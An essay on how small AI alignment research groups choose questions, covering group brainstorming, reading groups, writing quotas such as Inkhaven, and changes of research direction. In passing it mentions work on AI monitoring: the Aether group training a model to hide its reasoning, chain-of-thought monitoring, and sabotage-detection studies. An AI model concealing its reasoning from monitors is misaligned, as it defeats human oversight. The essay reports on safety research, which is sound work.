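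The group spent about six months failing to find an algorithm that passed. Garrabrant found one in March 2015, though he calls it "really hacky and ugly". *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) showed that the algorithm also passes a more general test, which covers any similar sequence whose truth values look like flips of a biased coin. Evan Lloyd, one of the paper's six authors, presented it at a conference in 2016 as the Los Angeles group's representative, according to MIRI's newsletter.

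Other work soon built on it. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* describes how Garrabrant and several colleagues separated two things a good reasoner should do. It should notice frequencies, as in the Benford test, and respect logical relationships, so that the probabilities of two contradictory claims never add up to more than 1. The researchers could achieve either alone, but the two methods seemed hard to combine.

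In February 2016, on his way to work, Garrabrant noticed that both were special cases of one condition. If the probabilities are prices at which people can bet, no gambler with finite starting wealth should be able to make unlimited profits. Suppose an algorithm prices two contradictory claims at 60% each. A gambler can bet against both for 40 cents each, and at least one bet pays a dollar, so the gambler gains at least 20 cents every time. A different kind of gambler can exploit an algorithm that gets the frequencies wrong. Garrabrant and his colleague Jessica Taylor worked out the core of a solution the same day, and it became *Logical Induction* (2016).

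This is durable progress, but it is harder to tell how much the group contributed. The members failed together for six months before one of them found the answer, and by the final step Garrabrant was a full-time employee at MIRI. But a conversation with one well-informed person had shown him early on that his first idea wasn't new, and Taylor supplied a missing piece within hours of his insight. The case is also not an independent test of the guide. Garrabrant had been at MIRI for more than three years when the institute published it, so the advice to start with one or two partners may well come partly from his experience.

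A group that mostly read could also produce good questions. *MIRIxUW workshop report* (Sam Eisenstat, 2015) describes a day in February 2015 when four people met in Waterloo, Canada, to discuss three texts on logical uncertainty. They spent most of the time on one text and worked out why its author had used a particular measure of distance between probabilities. Eisenstat explained a flaw in a related proposal and conjectured that an earlier version shared it. The group also found that they lacked some background, mainly in first-order logic, and he offered to lecture on it. Later that year Garrabrant proposed a conjecture about decision theory, which he or others then revised, and Eisenstat showed that both versions were false. It is impossible to say whether the reading days helped him do that or simply attracted someone who already could.

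### Why people who work alone produce more ideas

The first step of MIRI's meeting, in which everyone lists questions together, resembles brainstorming. Psychologists have spent decades comparing brainstorming groups with people working alone. They usually compare a "real" group, whose members talk, with a "nominal" group, whose members work separately. The researchers pool the nominal group's ideas and count duplicates once. Nominal groups typically produce more distinct ideas than real ones.

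Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, ran four experiments to find out why people produce fewer ideas in brainstorming groups than they do alone. One possible reason was free riding, meaning that people make less effort when nobody can tell who contributed what. In the first experiment, people produced more when they expected the researchers to assess them individually, but whether they worked alone or in a group still made a major difference. Another possible reason was fear of judgement. People working alone produced fewer ideas when they expected an evaluation, but a further experiment did not find that fear of judgement explained the gap between groups and individuals.

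The remaining explanation was production blocking, meaning that only one person can talk at a time. In the fourth experiment, Diehl and Stroebe put people in separate rooms and used lights to tell some of them when they had to wait for another speaker. Those people produced far fewer ideas even though they were sitting alone, and blocking accounted for most of the loss in real groups. A person holding on to one idea while listening to someone else's has little attention left for producing another.

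Later work supports this. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Mullen, Johnson and Salas, 1991) combined earlier studies and found that real groups produced fewer and worse ideas than people working alone. The gap was larger for bigger groups and when people spoke their ideas instead of writing them. Stroebe and Diehl reviewed attempts to remove blocking and found that even the best only brought groups level with people working alone. However, research summarised in *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity* found that without blocking, as when people type ideas into a shared system, reading other people's ideas can sometimes stimulate new ones.

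This is good evidence for splitting MIRI's meeting into pairs. If six people hold one conversation for 45 minutes, each has an average of seven and a half minutes to speak, compared with over twenty in pairs. On this evidence, members should probably also start by writing questions alone and in silence for ten minutes before they put them on the whiteboard, which takes little effort.

The experiments are less relevant to the conversations that follow. Participants in a brainstorming experiment try to produce many ideas for a problem they have been given, whereas a receiver in a MIRIx conversation tries to find out what one idea means. Two people who end an hour of this with a single precise question may have used it well. Garrabrant wouldn't have learned by working alone that Demski already had a better version of his proposal. Stroebe and Diehl argue that people go on believing in group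 discussion as a way to generate ideas because of an "illusion of group effectivity". A list of the questions members had before and after a meeting would therefore be better evidence that it was productive than the members' own word.

### What team size says about small groups

A much larger body of data may support MIRI's preference for small groups. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They found that small teams tended to disrupt a field with new ideas while large teams developed existing ones. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and their successes took longer to attract attention.

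Their measure of disruption looks at what later papers cite. If a paper changes its field's direction, later authors should cite it without also citing the work it was based on. Let a be the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, b the number that cite both it and its references, and c the number that cite only its references. The score is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

and runs from −1 to 1. With a = 6, b = 2 and c = 2, for example, the score is 0.4.

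Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli argue in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* that scores on this measure drift towards zero as reference lists get longer, regardless of how original the research is. A paper with 60 references gives later authors more chances to cite one of them than a paper with 15, which raises b and c. Teams and reference lists have grown over the same decades, so this drift could explain some of the apparent effect of team size. In *Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science* (2024), Vincent Holst and colleagues report that missing data also distorts scores. If a database has lost a paper's reference list, b and c are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anybody cites it.

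Even if the finding holds up, it is weak evidence that a new alignment group should start small. Wu and his colleagues compared finished products, so their data excludes a trio that met for three months and published nothing. People may also choose small teams for projects that suit them, in which case shrinking a team wouldn't make its work more original. The practical difficulty of agreeing on a direction and the time each person gets to speak are much stronger reasons to begin with two or three people.

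### The case for reading together

Under MIRI's rule that people read only when they need to answer a question, a group can miss relevant ideas because nobody suspects they exist. For example, a group trying to work out why its detector works on one set of prompts and fails on another may spend weeks inventing a test that statisticians have used for decades.

Some people would still take that risk. *Under what circumstances is "don't look at existing research" good advice?*, a 2019 online question, presents MIRI's advice alongside that of an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout. He starts by thinking about a problem without reading what others have written, because he expects existing work to be "confused and unhelpful" and doesn't want it to anchor him. *In defence of ignorant thinking* argues more modestly that as long as nobody knows the best way to frame a subject, a few people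 should try to frame it for themselves, even though each will probably get nowhere and have to learn the old work anyway. This argument is stronger for alignment than for, say, organic chemistry, but it is about what some people in a field should do, and a particular group may be better off reading.

The simplest benefit of reading is that it avoids duplicated work. If a project would take 20 working days and a literature search takes one, the search saves time on average when there is more than a 5% chance that it turns up an answer that makes the project unnecessary. For most empirical projects on language models, the chance is almost certainly higher than that. A search is less likely to help with a conceptual question, partly because much of the relevant thinking sits in forum posts under unfamiliar names, so asking someone who knows the area may be quicker. Demski gave Garrabrant this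 kind of help in a single conversation, and a mentor can do the same for a group that has no one like Demski.

Reading the same papers also gives a group a shared vocabulary. Four people who argue about whether a model is "aligned" may hold three different ideals of alignment, as Jha and colleagues found in the wider field, and a text that defines the word gives them a definition to accept or reject. But they may also adopt the text's assumptions along with its terms. If each member writes down their own questions before reading the first paper, the group at least has a record of what puzzled its members before the papers could influence them.

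Reading groups are also easier for newcomers to join. Someone with no questions of their own can still read a paper and say which paragraph they didn't follow, whereas a whiteboard session tends to favour people who are already confident. Even MIRI suggests that newcomers start with a paper. Peer teaching, which the AFFINE programme uses, is another way for newcomers to start.

#### Courses and journal clubs

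Structured courses can run reading groups for hundreds of people at a time. The best known in this field is BlueDot Impact's alignment course, formerly AGI Safety Fundamentals. Participants discuss set readings each week in a small group with a facilitator. In several versions of the course, they then spent a few weeks on a project of their own.

BlueDot judges its courses largely by where alumni go on to work. This measure suits an organisation that wants more people in the field, but it combines several outcomes. One participant may learn the standard arguments and never work on alignment. Another may get an alignment job they would have got anyway. A third may get the job because of the course and then work on questions their employer sets. None of these outcomes shows that reading and discussion help a group find its own question.

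Medicine has better evidence on the narrower question of what people learn. Hospitals have long run journal clubs, where doctors meet to discuss recent papers. In a 1988 randomised trial, Mark Linzer and colleagues assigned 44 junior doctors to either a journal club or seminars on other topics. The journal club improved the doctors' knowledge of statistics and epidemiology and, by their own account, their reading habits. A main aim of the club was to teach them to criticise papers, but it didn't measurably improve that ability.

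In 2011, Janet Harris and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of journal clubs. Participants commonly became more confident in judging research, and most studies that tested this skill found some improvement. But most of the evidence came from participants' own reports, and no study measured whether patients did better. Harris and colleagues thought mentoring and a structured checklist for appraising papers might help clubs work.

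A small alignment group can borrow the checklist. For every paper, it might ask what result would have changed the authors' minds, and what the group would do next if the paper's result is right. The second question is more useful for a group without an agenda, because it turns a reading meeting into a source of research questions. Doctors in a journal club weren't trying to produce research, and it is untested whether this approach leads to more of it.

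### Aether's first two weeks

Aether, an independent group that studies the safety of AI agents built on language models, combined the two approaches when it began full-time work in May 2025. Its members later published a frank account of their first two weeks, which they spent looking for a shared agenda.

They gave most of their time to exploring directions. They read other groups' agendas and recent papers, looked for gaps, and wrote project proposals. They also tried some quick experiments. Around this they held a series of structured discussions, which came to about eight and a half hours in total:

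- two hours listing as many problems, approaches and uncertainties in AI safety as they could, and another hour mapping who was working on what
- 90 minutes on how to do good research
- about three hours on what the group was for and what it should achieve in six months, with estimates of how well each goal would go in a bad, a middling and a good case
- an hour on how to manage projects.

They say the main benefit was that members came to agree on many background matters, so somebody could later say "that direction isn't neglected" and be understood. This is the shared-vocabulary argument for reading groups, applied to choosing a project. They rarely looked at the map of the field again and found its value hard to measure.

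The experiments went slowly. The group set aside a full day to train a model that hides its reasoning, both to explore a proposal and to practise working together. Software problems took up much of the day, and the group made only a little progress on the code. They continued for three mornings in the second week and reached their first training runs. The members concluded that they had underestimated how hard it is to get this kind of training working, and that a bit more empirical work would probably have been worthwhile.

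Aether's members also had to decide how to choose a project. They could generate several proposals and quickly commit to one or two, or they could form a broad agenda, run experiments across it and let a narrower project emerge. They took the second option because they couldn't tell from discussion alone which ideas were tractable. In retrospect they thought they had "probably spent too long with too many projects around" and had done too few experiments to narrow them down. The untested ideas took up discussion time every week, unlike the unopened boxes in Weitzman's search model, which take no effort to keep. Only experiments could have ruled some of those ideas out.

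They settled on studying whether people can catch a model's misbehaviour by monitoring its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. They had arrived with a couple of proposals on this subject, which their advisers already liked, so two weeks of broad exploration led them back to roughly where they had started. They may have had better reasons for the choice by then, but the early proposals may also have shaped what they read and which gaps they noticed. To find out which of these is happening, a group could write down its favourite direction before it starts reading, and the probability that it will still be the favourite afterwards.

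By the time Aether's account appeared, the group had written a post on a method it calls extract-and-evaluate monitoring, in which one model picks out the suspicious parts of another's reasoning and a separate model scores them. It then released a taxonomy, *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), and a fuller paper on monitoring, *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* (2026). Its members also dropped or cut back some of their early practices. They had planned weekly sessions in which they put research questions to their peers, but held them less often because the sessions weren't reliably useful. They kept a weekly two-hour reading group with researchers from the mentorship programme MATS and described it as "quite productive".

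## Fixed writing quotas

Some groups set a writing quota, such as 500 words a day or one post a week, that applies whatever the state of their ideas. They do this because a group can hold good meetings for three months and still have nothing to show anyone.

### Why a deadline might help

Suppose a member keeps saying in meetings that language models behave well only because they can tell when someone is testing them. Everyone nods, having a rough idea of what she means. If she has to write 500 words about it by the end of the day, she must decide what "can tell" means. She might mean that a model's written reasoning mentions the test, or that its behaviour would change if the test looked more like ordinary use, whatever the model writes. While writing, she may notice that she has evidence only for the first claim. A colleague can then object the next day, when it is still easy to change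 course.

*Thinkhaven*, a 2026 proposal for a month-long programme of exploratory thinking, would also require participants to write down at least one new question a day. Its author worries that people who dwell on a set of ideas can keep repeating the same thoughts without noticing. They have to make a confusion fairly definite to phrase it as a question.

Quotas may also help people finish projects. In *2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview*, the essayist Gwern models a project as a series of stages, where a failure at any stage leaves nothing for anyone else to use. If a paper takes six stages from first idea to publication, someone with a 50% chance of getting through each stage finishes about 1.6% of their projects. With a 60% chance at each stage, they finish 4.7%, or three times as many. (Gwern puts the difference at ten papers to one, which would require about thirteen stages.) A quota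 mainly improves the writing-up stage. Someone who writes up half of their completed work would double their output if a quota made them write up all of it. A quota doesn't help a group that is stuck at the first stage, finding an idea, unless writing also produces ideas.

Gwern's history is an argument against hurrying. From about 2011 he kept noticing hints that most progress in AI came from more computing power rather than cleverer algorithms. The thesis only "snapped into place" in 2020, when the paper on the language model GPT-3 came out. A daily writing deadline in 2012 would probably have produced many notes about the hints, but not the thesis.

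Advocates of daily writing often cite the blogger Scott Alexander's remark, quoted in *Halfhaven Forever*, that new bloggers who post every day rarely fail to get good. *In favor of Inkhaven but less* offers a different explanation. People tend to publish only what they feel good about, so those who publish daily may already write well quickly. Forcing others to publish daily might not have the same result. Someone would have to assign writing schedules at random to tell these explanations apart.

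### Boice's experiment

The psychologist Robert Boice did this in 1983, and Krashen (2002), in *Optimal Levels of Writing Management*, re-analysed his results. The volunteers were college teachers with doctorates. All had published something in the previous three years, but all complained of trouble completing written projects. They met the experimenter once a week and recorded how many pages they had written and what new ideas they'd had, up to four ideas per writing day. An idea counted if it was useful for the writer's work and new to the writer. Boice randomly assigned the volunteers to three groups:

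- The first group scheduled five sessions a week but at first wrote only when they felt like it, for about ten days. For the next 30 days they had to write three pages per session or give $15 to an organisation they despised.
- The second group began in the same way, for 15 scheduled days. For another 20 days they then had to write at every session whether they felt like it or not, with no page quota and no fine.
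- The third group agreed not to write for ten weeks and only recorded ideas.

Krashen had to read the figures for ideas off a graph, so they are approximate.

| Condition | Pages per day | New ideas per day | Ideas per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed not to write | 0.1–0.2 | 0.06–0.09 | – |
| Wrote at will | 0.3–0.4 | 0.21–0.32 | 0.8 |
| Wrote on a schedule | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.7 |
| Three pages or a fine | 3.2 | 1.39 | 0.43 |

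Krashen concludes that the schedule was arguably the clear winner. It tripled the output of people who had been writing at will and hardly changed their number of ideas per page. The fine produced more pages and more ideas but made the writing about half as efficient, and people wrote barely more than the three pages they needed to avoid paying.

Krashen's choice of winner depends on comparing ideas per page. If writers' time matters more than page count, ideas per hour would be the more useful figure. Krashen doesn't give it, and the fined writers may have written faster. They also had more than twice as many ideas in total as the people on a schedule, and for a group that lacks a question, the total could matter more than the ratio. But in a group, colleagues have to read the extra pages. When the first group went from writing at will to writing under threat, each person produced 2.8 more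 pages and about 1.1 more ideas a day, or a little under 0.4 new ideas per extra page.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the quota from that of the fine, because the same people had both. The participants judged their own ideas, and Krashen says it would be interesting to know whether the ideas people had under threat were as good as the others.

#### Sword's criticism

The education researcher Helen Sword was once enthusiastic about Boice's methods. She scheduled daily writing time, logged her minutes and found that this worked well for her. She also recruited several colleagues in turn to exchange logs with her every week, but each soon gave up. For *‘Write every day!’* (2016), she went back to the original studies and found much less support for daily writing than she had expected.

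Nobody has replicated Boice's study, whose 42 volunteers were self-identified procrastinators from campuses around Albany, New York. Only 27 finished, nine in each group. Nearly all of those who left blamed the nuisance of keeping records. Ten of the fifteen dropouts came from the group that had agreed not to write, so that group must have started with 19 people. The other two groups lost five of their 23. The dropouts therefore weaken the comparison between writing and not writing more than the comparison between a schedule and a fine.

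Sword had gone back to Boice's studies because of a surprising result in her own survey of academics in fifteen countries. She interviewed 100 successful researchers and collected questionnaires from 1,223 other academics, mostly people who had come to her writing workshops. In the first group 12.8% wrote, or at least aspired to write, every weekday, compared with 11.5% in the second. Only two of the 100 interviewees described a routine much like Boice's. One of the others, a computing scientist, objected that whenever he returns to a complex task he has to load the whole context into his head again. If that takes half an hour, he spends two and a half hours on it over five one-hour sessions, but only half an hour in a single five-hour block.

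Her survey shows that people can succeed without writing every day. It is much weaker evidence about whether a quota helps someone who isn't writing at all, which was Boice's question. Her interviewees were also mostly established researchers, and a group of beginners without a research question may need more pressure to write.

Any benefit from a quota may end when the pressure does. Krashen cites earlier work in which Boice found that people usually write much less once the rewards or punishments stop. In a later study, writers who kept regular sessions and also met regularly about them maintained their output for a year, while the output of those without meetings declined. By 1994 Boice recommended the "least pressure sufficient", with severe penalties only as a temporary last resort.

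### Paying for quantity

In a story from the book *Art & Fear*, often retold in arguments about quotas, a ceramics teacher graded half of a class on the total weight of their pots and the other half on the quality of a single pot. The best pots came from the half graded on weight. The story is only an anecdote, but Steven Kachelmeier, Laura Wang and Michael Williamson tested a similar idea in two experiments, run in 2019 or earlier and described in UT Austin's *To Stoke Creativity, Crank Out Ideas and Then Step Away*.

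Participants invented rebus puzzles, which represent a phrase with pictures and letters. In the first experiment, some earned money for every puzzle, some only for puzzles that met a standard of creativity, and some received a flat $25. An independent panel judged the puzzles. At first, neither incentive made people more creative than the flat fee did. When everyone came back to the task ten days later, those who had originally earned money for every puzzle produced more and better puzzles than the other groups.

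In the second experiment, half of the participants received a fixed amount and half earned money per puzzle. Those paid per puzzle again produced more puzzles at first, but not better ones. After a quiet 20-minute walk around campus, they produced more puzzles and better ones.

The result may not carry over to alignment research, because a puzzle takes minutes to invent and a panel can judge it at once, while a question about whether models have goals takes weeks and no panel agrees on what a good one looks like. If it does carry over, it favours a quota followed by a gap, so that people can set their rough ideas aside before returning to them. A daily deadline produces many rough ideas but leaves no time to go back to them.

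### Inkhaven

Inkhaven is the largest recent trial of a daily quota that involved alignment researchers. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, held it in Berkeley in November 2025. Each of the 41 residents had to publish at least 500 words every day for 30 days, and anyone who missed a day had to leave. No one had to leave, and according to the organisers' follow-up, *Is there no way to put more emphasis on quality*, the only lapse was one resident's deliberately short post on the last day.

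An online alternative, Halfhaven, asked for 30 posts in two months and could not expel anyone. *Halfhaven Digest 6 + Retrospective* reports that seven of its 23 participants finished and that the average was 13.1 posts. Inkhaven's threat of expulsion may explain part of the gap, but its residents had also paid a fee or won financial aid, many had set the month aside for writing, and they lived among people doing the same thing. Halfhaven's participants had jobs, and some had children.

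Thirty-six residents had filled in a feedback form by the last day. They were mostly enthusiastic about the month as a whole, but rated the format of 30 posts in 30 days only 6.4 out of 10 on average, with a median of 7. About as many residents had lowered their opinion of the format as had raised it. Nobody dropped out and nearly everyone replied, so the survey largely avoids bias from missing responses. The sample may still be skewed in the format's favour, because people who expected to hate daily publishing presumably didn't apply.

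Residents reported growing in most of the ways the survey asked about, but relatively little at coming up with ideas. For a group that doesn't yet know what to study, this is probably the survey's most discouraging result. One resident explained that they had arrived with plenty of ideas and came to write.

The complaints were mostly about the difficulty of writing long pieces. Several people said they had settled into writing medium-sized posts and never wrote anything big, and one admitted to a lot of filler. *Inkhaven* (2025), a resident's memoir, praises the quota and says it made everything else about the month effective, but the resident also had to split long essays to fill several days. The organiser, Ben Pace, noticed the same problem less than halfway through. He wrote in *8 Questions for the Future of Inkhaven* that people often cut an idea off early to publish it, rather than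 letting it develop or doing more research.

Residents published later and later in the evening, although Pace had argued that the quota was easy because a person who types 40 words a minute can type 500 words in twelve and a half minutes. After ten days, about a fifth of posts had gone out after 11 p.m. Of the residents who reported how many finished posts they had in reserve, most had none.

#### Feedback came last

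The deadline at Inkhaven often delayed criticism, although deadlines are supposed to bring it sooner. Pace had invited well-known writers to comment on drafts, and on the second day he sorted the residents into groups of five for feedback. About half the residents didn't go. After that there was a daily sign-up, but on most days no group met.

In *I finished Inkhaven*, the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen recalls that he often struggled to find an idea, started late and finished just before the deadline, too late for anyone to read a draft. He suggests a two-day cycle in which a writer drafts a post on the first day, somebody reviews it that evening, and the writer revises it on the second day while drafting the next one. The writer would still publish every day. Lermen nevertheless recommends the Inkhaven residency to people who want to improve their research, partly because coding assistants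 have made coding skill less of an advantage and writing skill more of one.

#### Demski's 29 posts

Abram Demski, who had started the first MIRIx group with Garrabrant in 2014, came to Inkhaven as a contributing writer and mentor, with a stock of drafts and outlines. In *Inkhaven Retrospective*, his thirtieth post of the month, he said that the other 29 were mostly of lower quality than his usual work. He called some of them "sacrifice posts", which he wrote quickly so that he could spend longer on a few serious pieces such as "Condensation", a long post about a theory of concepts.

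He thought many of the posts probably wouldn't have existed otherwise, and certainly not so soon. (His original sentence omitted the "not", as a reader pointed out.) He mostly hadn't read the comments, because answering them would have taken time he needed for the next post. In the second week he was too exhausted to write in the afternoons, until he learned to finish in the morning. He left with at least 26 drafts he still wanted to complete and a plan to publish once a week, a target he had struggled to meet before.

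Demski sensibly met the quota with quick posts and spent the time he saved on ones that needed more work. This works for someone who already knows which ideas deserve the time. He was also mostly writing up things he had thought about for a while, so his month is weak evidence about whether a daily quota helps people find something to think about.

#### The April 2026 round

The second round was larger. Slime Mold Time Mold's *Links for April 2026* (2026) reports about 55 residents, only one of whom missed a day, and more than 1,500 posts totalling over 800,000 words. If the true totals are close to these figures, the average post was a little over 500 words, close to the minimum. Boice's fined writers also stayed close to their quota of three pages.

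This round is less informative about research, because the writers were more varied. The blogger henryaj, in *Opinionated advice on doing Inkhaven*, describes the first group as very focused on AI and related interests, whereas the second also had poets, novelists and playwrights. But one resident who did write about AI gives a useful account in *Inkhaven the 548th metapost*. Some of the posts drew on ideas the author had been thinking about for years, and written this quickly they "came out like garbage". A guide to juggling that took little effort did far better. An editor then suggested posting travel stories to leave more time for the AI pieces, which were the author's best work. The author agreed, but then wrote travel stories for the rest of the residency, producing thirteen instalments about a long walk and a visit to some temples. The same approach had worked for Demski, who used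 it to write "Condensation".

A third round was announced for 10 November to 11 December 2026. The organiser, Vishal Prasad, denies in *Inkhaven 3* (2026) that most of the earlier writing was "slop", but wants future cohorts to produce better, more ambitious work. He has planned more workshops and events, but expects the largest effect to come from choosing more selectively from more applicants for about 40 places, which changes who writes rather than the quota.

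### Refine's blog post days

Refine, an incubator that the company Conjecture hosted in London in 2022 for people with unusual ideas about alignment, used a much gentler version. It occasionally set a day for everyone to publish something, but nobody had to leave for missing a deadline.

The first blog post day came after a week of readings, discussions and exercises about how people come to know things, according to *Refine's First Blog Post Day*. The second came a week later, after the participants had begun their own research, and produced fewer posts. The organiser was still pleased, because even those who published nothing had done interesting research or reading while trying to write.

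For the third blog post day, the organisers announced on Monday that posts were due on Friday, and participants used the week differently. *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week* explains that the organisers mainly wanted to push participants to seek feedback. At that stage they cared more about generating ideas than about making them clear to outsiders, which they left for the following month. Four participants published posts, and a fifth, who was trying out a support role, wrote nothing.

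One participant began with a list called *All the posts I will never write*. By the third day they were publishing short notes, and they later listed what had helped. Short notes were easier to finish than posts, and drafts were easier to finish after being set aside for a while. It also helped to lower expectations, to start from something already explained to a friend or posted online, and to have people nearby who really wanted to read the result. Writing with a partner sometimes helped but often failed when the two wanted different things from the piece. Transcripts of spoken rants were too messy to use.

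This is one person's list and can't show that the days caused anything, but it is consistent with the puzzle experiments about leaving work alone for a while. It also suggests that the size of the piece matters as much as the deadline, since a researcher who can't finish an essay by Friday may well manage three paragraphs.

### What lasted

Nobody appears to have counted how often later research used a post from Inkhaven or from Refine's blog post days. Inkhaven's organisers display about 30 essays that did especially well on LessWrong, on the technology site Hacker News, or in the residents' votes, and Prasad lists many others he admires. These lists reflect attention in the weeks after publication, and a post can get hundreds of votes without ever helping anyone with a problem.

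The organisers have measured only one of the four signs of durable progress, a skill that carries over, and only for publishing regularly. By the time they announced the April round, 30 of the first 41 residents were still submitting posts, at an average of about one a week. That is a good rate, but the organisers don't say how often those 30 published before they came. Many residents were already bloggers, and everyone had to send in existing writing to get a place.

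Anyone could check the other signs, because the posts are public. A reader could see which later papers build on the alignment posts from November 2025, and count how many of those posts turned a vague question into a testable one or recorded a dead end in enough detail to warn the next person. One of Pace's readers also suggested a comparison group. The organisers would record which applicants they had narrowly accepted or rejected, and later ask somebody who didn't know which ones had attended to judge how their writing developed. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

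Outside use also depends on readers having the time. *Metric haven* compares activity on LessWrong before and during the first residency. The number of posts rose 57%, from 477 to 749, and about two dozen people were responsible for the growth. The median vote score for everyone else's posts fell from 16 to 13. Other things may have contributed to the fall, but two readers commented that they had found the volume tiring or had considered unsubscribing from some of the participants. A group of four can't write enough to overwhelm a forum, but it can easily write more than its own advisers have time to read.

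### Daily, weekly and milestone quotas

Writing quotas can be due daily or weekly, or when the group reaches an agreed milestone, such as the end of a pilot study or the decision to drop a research direction.

| Quota | What it rewards | What it tends to squeeze out |
|---|---|---|
| Daily, about 500 words | starting at once, and writing up ideas one already has | long arguments, reading, replies to criticism |
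| Weekly or fortnightly, 2,500–3,500 words | developing one argument and revising it | quick notes on half-formed ideas |
| At a milestone | a complete result, or a clear reason for stopping | early feedback, if the milestone keeps moving |

A daily quota works best for getting people to publish when they otherwise wouldn't, which is how Inkhaven used it. A Halfhaven participant found the first week or two useful, but after that, more posts no longer meant more worthwhile posts, so the participant left the schedule. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it. Language models have made a word count even easier to satisfy, since a model can turn two sentences into a passable essay. *Thinkhaven* therefore proposes counting only words that a person wrote. A reader of the proposal warned that participants would often ask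 boring questions that a model could answer, and the author replied that mentors would push them to do better.

Several people who tried the daily quota, or watched others try it, would prefer a weekly one. Pace sketched a "Weekhaven" with a single post of at least 3,500 words a week, which would let people read for whole days without writing. *In favor of Inkhaven but less* describes a weekly quota its author had kept since August 2025, with two misses in about four months. The author paid two friends for each miss and set the payment at the smallest amount that reliably produced a post, which is close to Boice's later advice. The author thinks the slower pace led to much better posts, including some that needed research or new ideas.

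*Thinkhaven* proposes that participants write 500 words a day in a public journal, which needn't reach any conclusion, and publish a 2,500-word post every two weeks for outsiders to criticise. Someone who has found nothing can publish a tidied version of their notes and say so. The posts are two weeks apart because even a week may be too short to come up with something new. The author could write over 2,000 words a day at Inkhaven while mostly explaining existing ideas, but found a weekly deadline too tight when trying out the Thinkhaven format. The author had tested the format for about a week and calls both word counts adjustable. The format drew on a period in 2022 when Lightcone's staff each tried to write a post's worth of material a day and read one another's every morning.

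Any quota that outsiders will judge also faces a more basic objection when the group still lacks a question. *AFFINE*, a retrospective on an alignment theory seminar, argues that people in an unsettled field can reliably produce clear results quickly only by accepting someone's framing of the problem too early. A private journal avoids some of the pressure to do that, because writers can end an entry still confused.

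A milestone quota works better than the other two for recording dead ends. If the detector project fails after three weeks, the group has to write two pages on what it tried and why it stopped, while somebody still remembers the settings. But a group can put off reaching the milestone indefinitely, so the quota needs a stopping rule with a date.

If each member of a group of four wrote 500 words every weekday for twelve weeks, the group would produce 120,000 words that nobody outside it would read. Writing short internal notes two or three times a week, and a longer piece every two weeks for a named outside reader, would probably bring most of the benefit with much less effort, although nobody has tested that combination. The reader should agree in advance to reply within a few days, and the group should leave time to respond to the reader's comments before the next piece is due.

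## Frequent changes of direction

A group can meet its writing quota every week and still change direction so often that the writing never leads to a result. It can also stay too long with a direction that will never work. How much a group loses by changing direction depends largely on whether it changes its method, question or goal.

Suppose the group that wants to detect hidden goals has built a detector that reads a model's internal activity. If the group changes its method, it might read the model's written reasoning instead. It still wants to catch hidden goals, so it can run both detectors on the same models and see which does better. If the group changes its question, it might ask how training gives models hidden goals. The models it has trained are still useful, but the detector's scores are now of little use. If the group changes its goal, its members might decide that ordinary mistakes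 by AI systems matter more than hidden goals, and then even a perfect detector would not achieve what they now want.

Members of a group don't always agree about which of these they have done.

### The MIRI team mentored by Nate Soares

Thomas Kwa's year at MIRI is unusually well documented because four members of the team and their mentor each gave an account in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*. Kwa, Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett started in September 2022. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined around January 2023, and Jeremy Gillen in May. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, and nobody else had more than a year and a half of research experience. Their mentor was Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, who talked to them for about four hours a day in one week out of every six.

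The team began with what Soares calls the "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities might carry over to new situations further than its alignment does, so that it becomes much more capable without staying safe. According to Barnett, they first asked how various alignment proposals would fail, usually for this reason, and how to get around the failures. Later they concentrated on understanding Soares's view of the problem, and the project became a search for basic insights about idealised goal-directed thinking. Kwa says that for most of the year they would examine a problem or an angle, realise that it was intractable or not what they wanted, and abandon it after a few days to months.

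Barnett thinks part of the trouble was an unstated disagreement about the goal. Soares later seemed to believe that the project had been about understanding cognition from the beginning, which isn't how Barnett remembers it. Barnett thinks the team would probably have chosen different and better things to work on if it had known this at the start. He guesses that Soares either wanted to see whether the members would find good directions on their own or thought that telling people what to do goes badly. Barnett says the team often lost multiple months on work that Soares didn't see as promising, and that this should have been avoidable.

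The meeting schedule must have made this worse. A team that started something unpromising the day after one of Soares's visits could work on it for five weeks before he discussed it with them at length. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week, but Soares said that would be more demanding for him.

Kwa also lost time on two side projects. Frustrated by the lack of concrete problems, he asked what else Soares would approve of, and they came up with two ideas. One was to build a system with readable workings that could solve Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The other was to understand how neural networks imitate a style. Kwa worked on these intermittently for a few months without much progress. When he went back for advice, he learned that Soares had never been very excited about either.

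Near the end, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher from outside the project. He pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left sooner had he known about them. The main one was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for many easy discoveries to remain. An outsider could presumably have told them this months before, but the team rarely discussed its work with anyone else, partly because of an agreement to keep Soares's ideas private.

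#### What the members learned

Kwa thought the team had learned very little from the directions it abandoned, usually only that they were intractable or irrelevant. He did learn to think more concretely about cognition, and by the end he understood the alignment problem much better, though he noted that the whole field had gained more concrete research directions in the same year.

Gillen says he learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. He still calls the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment, and estimates that communication problems with Soares roughly halved its speed. He found Kwa's complaint about the lack of concrete problems odd, because the team was there largely to learn how to turn vague confusions into concrete problems. Kwa replied that people practising a skill should choose problems they can solve at least half the time, and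 the team wasn't managing that.

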